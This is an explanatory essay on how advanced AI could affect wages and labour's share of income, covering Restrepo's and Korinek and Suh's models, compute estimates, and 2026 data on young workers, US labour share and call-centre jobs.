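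Suppose an AI runs on chips that cost $4 an hour, about what Anthropic's research agents cost to run. In an hour, the AI can reconcile 100 accounts or interview ten clients, while a person can reconcile one account or interview one client. The AI gives up ten reconciliations for each interview it does, and the person gives up only one, so the person should do the interviews.

If an AI can conduct an interview for 40 cents and a human interviewer needs an hour to do the same, nobody will pay her more than 40 cents an hour. If the AI's chips cost $400 an hour, she could earn up to $40. The price of compute changes the most she can earn, even though her comparative advantage stays the same. At 40 cents an hour, she couldn't live on her wages, and a minimum wage of even a dollar would put her out of work.

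### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens to wages in the long run under two assumptions. The first is that some finite amount of compute can replace a person at every kind of work, including physical work done through machines. The second is that the world's compute keeps growing without limit. (Restrepo discloses that he has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

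He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too, or its value rises without limit. Bottlenecks are similar to weak links. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science. He calls other work supplementary because the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it and without its price rising very far. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples, and thinks academic economics may be another.

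AI eventually automates all bottleneck work, meaning work the economy can't grow without. Suppose only electricians maintain the power grid, and AI does everything else. As compute grows, everything else expands while the number of electricians stays the same, so an extra hour of their work becomes more valuable. Eventually that hour is worth more than the compute needed to replace it, and the grid's owner moves some compute to maintenance. This is why the AI "country" in Ricardo's story doesn't stick to its speciality. It grows so large that it has to produce some of everything that growth requires.

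From then on, electricians' wages depend on the compute they save. If renting enough compute to do an electrician's job costs $15 an hour, an employer won't pay a person more than that, and competition between employers will keep the wage from falling much below it. A potter whose work remains unautomated earns less than it would cost to replace her, because otherwise somebody would have replaced her. So supplementary work can offer a secure job but not a wage that rises with the economy.

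Once AI does all the bottleneck work, labour's share of national income can't exceed

human compute ÷ (human compute + the world's computers)

where "human compute" is the amount needed to replace everybody. That number stays put if the population does, while the number of computers grows, so the share falls towards zero. Wages don't have to fall for this to happen. If total wages rose from $60 trillion to $70 trillion while income rose from $100 trillion to $7,000 trillion, labour's share would drop from 60% to 1%.

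Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before. A thousand typical workers who together earned $60 million a year before AGI could move to a "no-AGI zone" and go on producing $60 million worth of goods in the old way. In a competitive economy, moving them could not raise total output, so they must already contribute at least $60 million where they are, and their wages reflect that. The argument applies to workers as a group, so some could still lose a great deal. It fails if the zone needs land, energy or minerals that are also in demand in the AI economy. Restrepo accepts this but expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy too.

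How wages change before AI can do every task depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only once it becomes worthwhile, and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful but no AI can yet do a task, firms automate it as soon as one can. An electrician whose last unautomated task is automated in this second case takes a sudden pay cut, because his wage had included a premium for work that only people could do.

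### When AI also does the science

In the basic model, only more compute makes the economy grow. Restrepo then lets AI do research as well, with ideas getting harder to find as knowledge advances. An exponent, β, measures how quickly they get harder, and the long-run growth rates are

growth of technology = growth of compute ÷ β

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

Jones and Tonetti's assumptions about ideas correspond to a β of 3. If compute grew by 30% a year, technology would then improve by about 10% a year and output would grow by about 40%, which is extremely fast but steady rather than explosive.

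Workers do better in the extension than in the basic model. Better technology makes a unit of compute produce more, so it also raises the value of a person whose work saves that compute. In Restrepo's equations, wages would grow by 10% a year, the same rate as technology. Labour's share of income would still fall towards zero, because output would grow four times as fast as wages.

Output does not explode in Restrepo's model because he assumes that compute grows at a rate set in advance. Korinek and Suh instead let the economy invest its extra output in more machines. In their model, enough automation leads to infinite output within a finite time, and wages rise with it. They add that scarce resources would probably stop this eventually.

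### How much compute it would take

Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. Suppose everyone learned how to build AGI tomorrow, and replacing a worker took as much compute as a brain. Even at the low estimate for the brain, all the world's computers could replace only 100,000 of its eight billion people. Compute would be very expensive, and most wages would hardly change.

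*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mistakenly gives the combined power of all human brains as 10^18. By that figure, today's computers would be a thousand times as powerful as humanity, but they are much weaker.

The table shows how long compute would take to match eight billion people. At that point, labour's share of income could be at most 50%.

| Operations a second needed to replace one person | Eight billion people, compared with 10^21 | Years if compute doubles every two years | Years if it doubles every year |
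| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 | 8 million times | 46 | 23 |
| 10^16 | 80,000 times | 33 | 16 |
| 10^15 | 8,000 times | 26 | 13 |
| 10^13 | 80 times | 13 | 6 |

Lowering the limit on labour's share to 1% would take between six and seven more doublings. Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, which would make human work a tiny part of the economy.

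The last row is included because replacing a worker may not take as much compute as a brain uses. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word needs roughly 200 billion operations per word, or 10^13 a second at 50 words a second. If a model of that size could do a whole job, the long run would be much closer. Restrepo's figure for the world's computers is also an estimate for early 2023, so the gap must have narrowed since. Even if capacity has grown tenfold, matching eight billion brains at 10^16 operations a second each would still take 8,000 times that capacity.

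Compute may also grow more slowly than it used to. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report in *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's paper, that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. At 8% a year, with no increase in spending, an 80,000-fold gap would take about 150 years to close. They note that the parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer but are subject to the same physical limits.

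Better algorithms could make up the difference. According to the same comments, they did as much for language model training from 2014 to 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in hardware would have. If the compute needed to run a model in place of a worker fell by the same factor, the gap would shrink from 80,000-fold to less than fourfold. But savings in training don't necessarily carry over to running a model.

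Another reason Thompson and colleagues expect a slow transition is that some abilities seemed to need enormous amounts of compute. Later results have weakened that argument. Their example was the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which the best score in August 2025 was 16%, but a year later GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the next version of the test. Their argument about cost is stronger. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

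### How wages can rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh's model shows why full automation could be bad for workers even if partial automation has been good for them. In the model, tasks differ in how much computing they require, and a moving frontier separates the tasks machines can do from those that still need people. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another.

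Suppose there are ten units of machinery for each unit of labour, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If a is the share of tasks that machines do, their formulas become

output = 1 ÷ (a² ÷ 10 + (1 − a)²)

wage = output² × (1 − a)²

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
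| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation raises wages because it puts idle machinery to use and lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks. Later, wages fall because too many people are competing for too few tasks. Once more than about 91% of tasks are automated, some people have to go back to tasks that machines also do, and a worker earns no more than a unit of machinery. By then, wages have fallen by almost four-fifths from their peak, although 9% of tasks may still be impossible to automate.

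The first and last rows also help explain a disagreement about Restrepo's no-AGI zone. He compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, and workers in the table are exactly as well off under full automation as they are with none. Thompson and colleagues reply that today's economy is already partly automated. Workers who start from the 70% row could lose a lot. They could retreat to a zone with today's machines, but they would have to pay as much for those machines as buyers in the AI economy would.

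The table holds the amount of machinery fixed. In practice, automation makes machinery more profitable, so people build more of it, and labour becomes scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe the path of wages as a race between automation and this investment, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 1% of people's remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year, like output |
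| Bout of automation | A large share within a few years, then a long tail | Collapse, then recover from about year nine |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | Collapse after about three years |

The five- and 20-year figures come from a 2023 forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In both AGI scenarios, output grows much faster than it does now, eventually by 18% a year, while wages stay at their new low level.

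With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, wages grow fastest if people lose 9% of their remaining tasks each year, and they stop growing at 18%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate in the United States has been 1.7% since 1950, so on this model automation could speed up fivefold and still be good for wages. The exact thresholds are unreliable because they come from an economy whose machinery is productive enough to sustain growth of 18% a year. The more reliable result is that a given amount of automation does much less harm over 50 years than over five.

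Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals or some other fixed input receives a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour loses its scarcity value after 25 years. Thompson and colleagues raise the same problem for Restrepo's model, in which compute and people are the only scarce inputs.

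A government could keep wages up by holding automation back. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would have to start in about year 14 for wages to keep growing. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but the economy would eventually lose nearly all the output it could have had. Taxing the owners of compute and giving everyone an income would reduce output far less. Restrepo mentions this option along with public ownership of compute. Thompson and colleagues think such payments might become necessary if the owners of AI systems gained overwhelming political power and workers no longer earned what they contributed.

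### Work that people want a person to do

Sport is the clearest exception to the idea that compute can replace any worker. A machine can already throw a javelin further than any athlete, but nobody would buy a ticket to watch it. Thompson and colleagues point out that spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. Chess supports their point, since computers have beaten the best players for decades and people still follow the human world championship.

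Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work, such as that of priests and judges, that societies might reserve for people even after machines could do it. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing. But demand for people in these jobs could fade. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would become hard to justify letting a human judge send anyone to prison. And a robot indistinguishable from a human priest might replace one without the congregation knowing.

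Restrepo responds that a machine can make up for its lack of humanity with enough compute. He asks the reader to imagine an AI that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on seeing a person. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor because it lacked the human touch.

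People buy some services for their results. A parent takes a child to the doctor to get the child well, and most patients go to therapy to get well too. Sport is different because a person's effort is part of what the customer is buying, and more compute can't supply that effort.

How much this would help workers depends on how much people spend on services that only humans can provide as they get richer. Suppose total income rises twentyfold, from $100 trillion to $2,000 trillion a year, and people spend 5% of it on these services. That would be $100 trillion a year, more than the $60 trillion wage bill in the earlier example. Labour's share would then settle at about 5% instead of falling to zero. If spending on these services stopped growing once people had enough of them, Restrepo's result would hold.

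Even if people still paid for human work, the money might not be spread widely. A few hundred athletes can entertain a billion people, whereas care work, teaching and hospitality need workers in every location. A society that wanted human nurses would therefore employ far more people than one that wanted only human footballers.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

No system yet does every task, so data from 2026 can't test these long-run predictions, but they can show whether the worker displacement that comes first has begun.

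The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 US firms, covering 4.6 million workers in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The lab ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. From November 2022 to April 2026, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth.

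The gap is much wider among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, and rose by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Over the whole period, that amounts to about 12% fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations and 7% more in the least exposed. Young people's employment also did worse in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to AI, but showed no clear pattern in those where people mostly work alongside it.

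This is what displacement would look like if firms cut staff by hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing experienced people. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) similarly suggests that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

Other researchers interpret the evidence differently, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reviews their work. One study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work, which is common in the same occupations, though the lab's own researchers still found the pattern after allowing for remote work. Another found that some of the decline may have started before ChatGPT. A Danish study found the same pattern by age but no difference between firms that encouraged their staff to use AI and firms that didn't, which counts against AI as the cause. In support of the AI explanation, a study of US résumés and job advertisements found that junior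 employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that hadn't.

The sample includes only firms that stayed in the data for all five years, so it misses any young programmers who went to work for start-ups. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely affects the total.

### Labour's share of US income

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. That put 2026 on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Both Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's predict a falling share, but it was falling long before AI could do office work. Official figures cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026), which use a different measure, show a drop from 67.8% in 1987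 to 58.4% in 2019.

Economists have several explanations for the earlier decline besides technology, including globalisation, weaker unions, an ageing population and the growing market power of large companies. All of these could still be having an effect. The AI boom could also lower the share without displacing any workers, because gross domestic income includes an allowance for equipment wearing out, and data centres are full of expensive chips that firms replace after a few years.

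The Stanford lab's summary of national statistics needs careful reading for the same reason. The lab tracks 12 signs that AI is transforming the economy, and as of May 2026 it found strong evidence for two, mild evidence for three and none for seven. One of the two strong signs is the rising share of income that goes to capital, which the lab describes as a long-running trend. Productivity growth, which ought to jump if machines were replacing people on a large scale, was in line with recent years.

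Labour's share of income can fall without wages falling, as the first rows of the Korinek and Suh table show. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that more automation would still raise average wages in all 12 rich countries they studied.

Their estimates deserve some suspicion because the formula for the effect on wages includes the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the result depends on the unit used to measure capital. Counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars could turn the estimated gain for the United States into a loss. Autor and Kausik also say that the result wouldn't hold if companies' market power had caused the decline.

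### Call centres

Call centres are a better place to look for displacement, because chatbots do much of the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts the number of call centre jobs worldwide at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number at the end of the quarter was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009.

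The timing of the decline in call-centre jobs fits AI well, but firms have other ways to do without these staff. Customers can now change a booking or dispute a charge in an app that doesn't use AI, and some of the decline may be a correction after companies hired heavily during the pandemic. Work is also moving between countries. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that overseas call centres were still adding jobs rapidly in August. This is hard to reconcile with Revelio Labs' description of call centres as a shrinking route into office work in middle- and lower-income countries. Still, where a company has moved its calls abroad, cheaper workers rather than machines have taken the jobs lost at home.

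If AI caused even part of the fall, workers can take only limited reassurance from doing supplementary work. Restrepo lists customer support as possibly supplementary, and Lichtenberg takes Restrepo's paper to mean that most supplementary jobs won't be automated because they aren't worth automating. But whether a job is worth automating also depends on what the automation costs. A chatbot needs very little compute to answer a routine question about a delayed parcel, so a company has good reason to automate the call even though the economy could grow without it.
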